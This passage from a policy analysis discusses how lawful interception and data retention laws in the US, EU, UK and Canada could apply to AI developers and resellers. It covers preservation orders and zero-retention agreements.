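Interception under CALEA depends on the carrier being able to isolate one subscriber. An AI developer can easily isolate one account, but if the suspect uses a reseller, an order to copy all future prompts from the reseller's account would also capture its other customers' prompts.

Suppose a reseller has 500 customers who send an average of 200 requests a day each, and the police are interested in one of them. Intercepting the reseller's traffic at the developer for 30 days would collect three million requests, of which about 6,000 would belong to the suspect. The police would have to search all three million to find them, unless the reseller had attached a separate code to each customer's requests.

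Only the reseller can reliably isolate its customer, so an interception duty for AI would have to cover resellers too. Honest resellers could probably do this with the gateway software they already use for billing. Those that sell stolen or prohibited access wouldn't comply, and many are outside the reach of American or European police. Telephone regulators have a similar problem with unregistered prepaid SIM cards, but the licensed carrier can still follow an individual phone from one call to the next.

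Most telephone conversations disappear if nobody records them, so police need a live interception to hear them, but AI developers often already have the last 30 days of prompts. If suspicion arises within that time, an order to preserve one account's records, known as a quick freeze, gives investigators much of what they want without any duty to store everyone else's. European police correctly object that a quick freeze can't recover deleted data, but this supports acting quickly more than it supports keeping everybody's conversations for a year.

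Live interception would add most when a customer has a zero-retention agreement, because the developer may have no stored prompts to preserve. A court could order the developer to start keeping that customer's prompts. Such an order would expose far fewer people than a ban on zero-retention agreements, though it would reveal nothing about the customer's past requests.

### Which laws would reach AI services

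Whether existing interception and retention laws cover an AI service depends mostly on how they define the companies they apply to. CALEA and Germany's bill both leave out model developers.

Any new EU retention law could go further. TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* lists messaging apps, hosting providers, file-sharing services and cloud storage among the services under discussion. A chatbot that stores conversations might count as one of these, and Amazon Bedrock might count as hosting. But the EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that governments can't impose general retention of personal data on hosting providers either, so a law covering AI companies would face the same limits as telephone retention.

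Microsoft has suggested that the law may need to exempt firms that serve other businesses where the duties would be disproportionate, according to González Vidal and Mildebrath. That is reasonable for a company that sells accounting software, but it could create a large gap for AI, because most API customers and many resellers' customers are businesses. A better exemption would depend on a company's size and the risk its service creates.

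British law may already reach some AI services. The 2016 Act covers services that help people create, manage or store communications sent over a network, wording that Parliament intended to include webmail and cloud storage. A chatbot that drafts and stores messages could plausibly fall within it, but it is less clear whether a plain API would. Since companies can't normally disclose retention notices, outsiders may never find out how the government interprets the definition.

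Canada's Bill C-2, introduced in June 2025, is the clearest example of a proposed law that would have covered AI. It would have applied to "electronic service providers" that serve people in Canada or do business there. It defined an electronic service to include creating, storing, processing or transmitting information in digital form, which every hosted AI model does. The government could have required a class of "core providers" to build and maintain the ability to give authorities access to information, and could have issued orders to other providers individually. Police would still have needed separate legal authority to obtain a user's conversations.

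The bill didn't single out AI companies, and the government might never have designated any. In October 2025, the government put many of the border and immigration measures into another bill, C-12, but left out the lawful-access provisions. Any later Canadian bill needs checking for the same definition, which could cover a developer even if the bill never mentions artificial intelligence.
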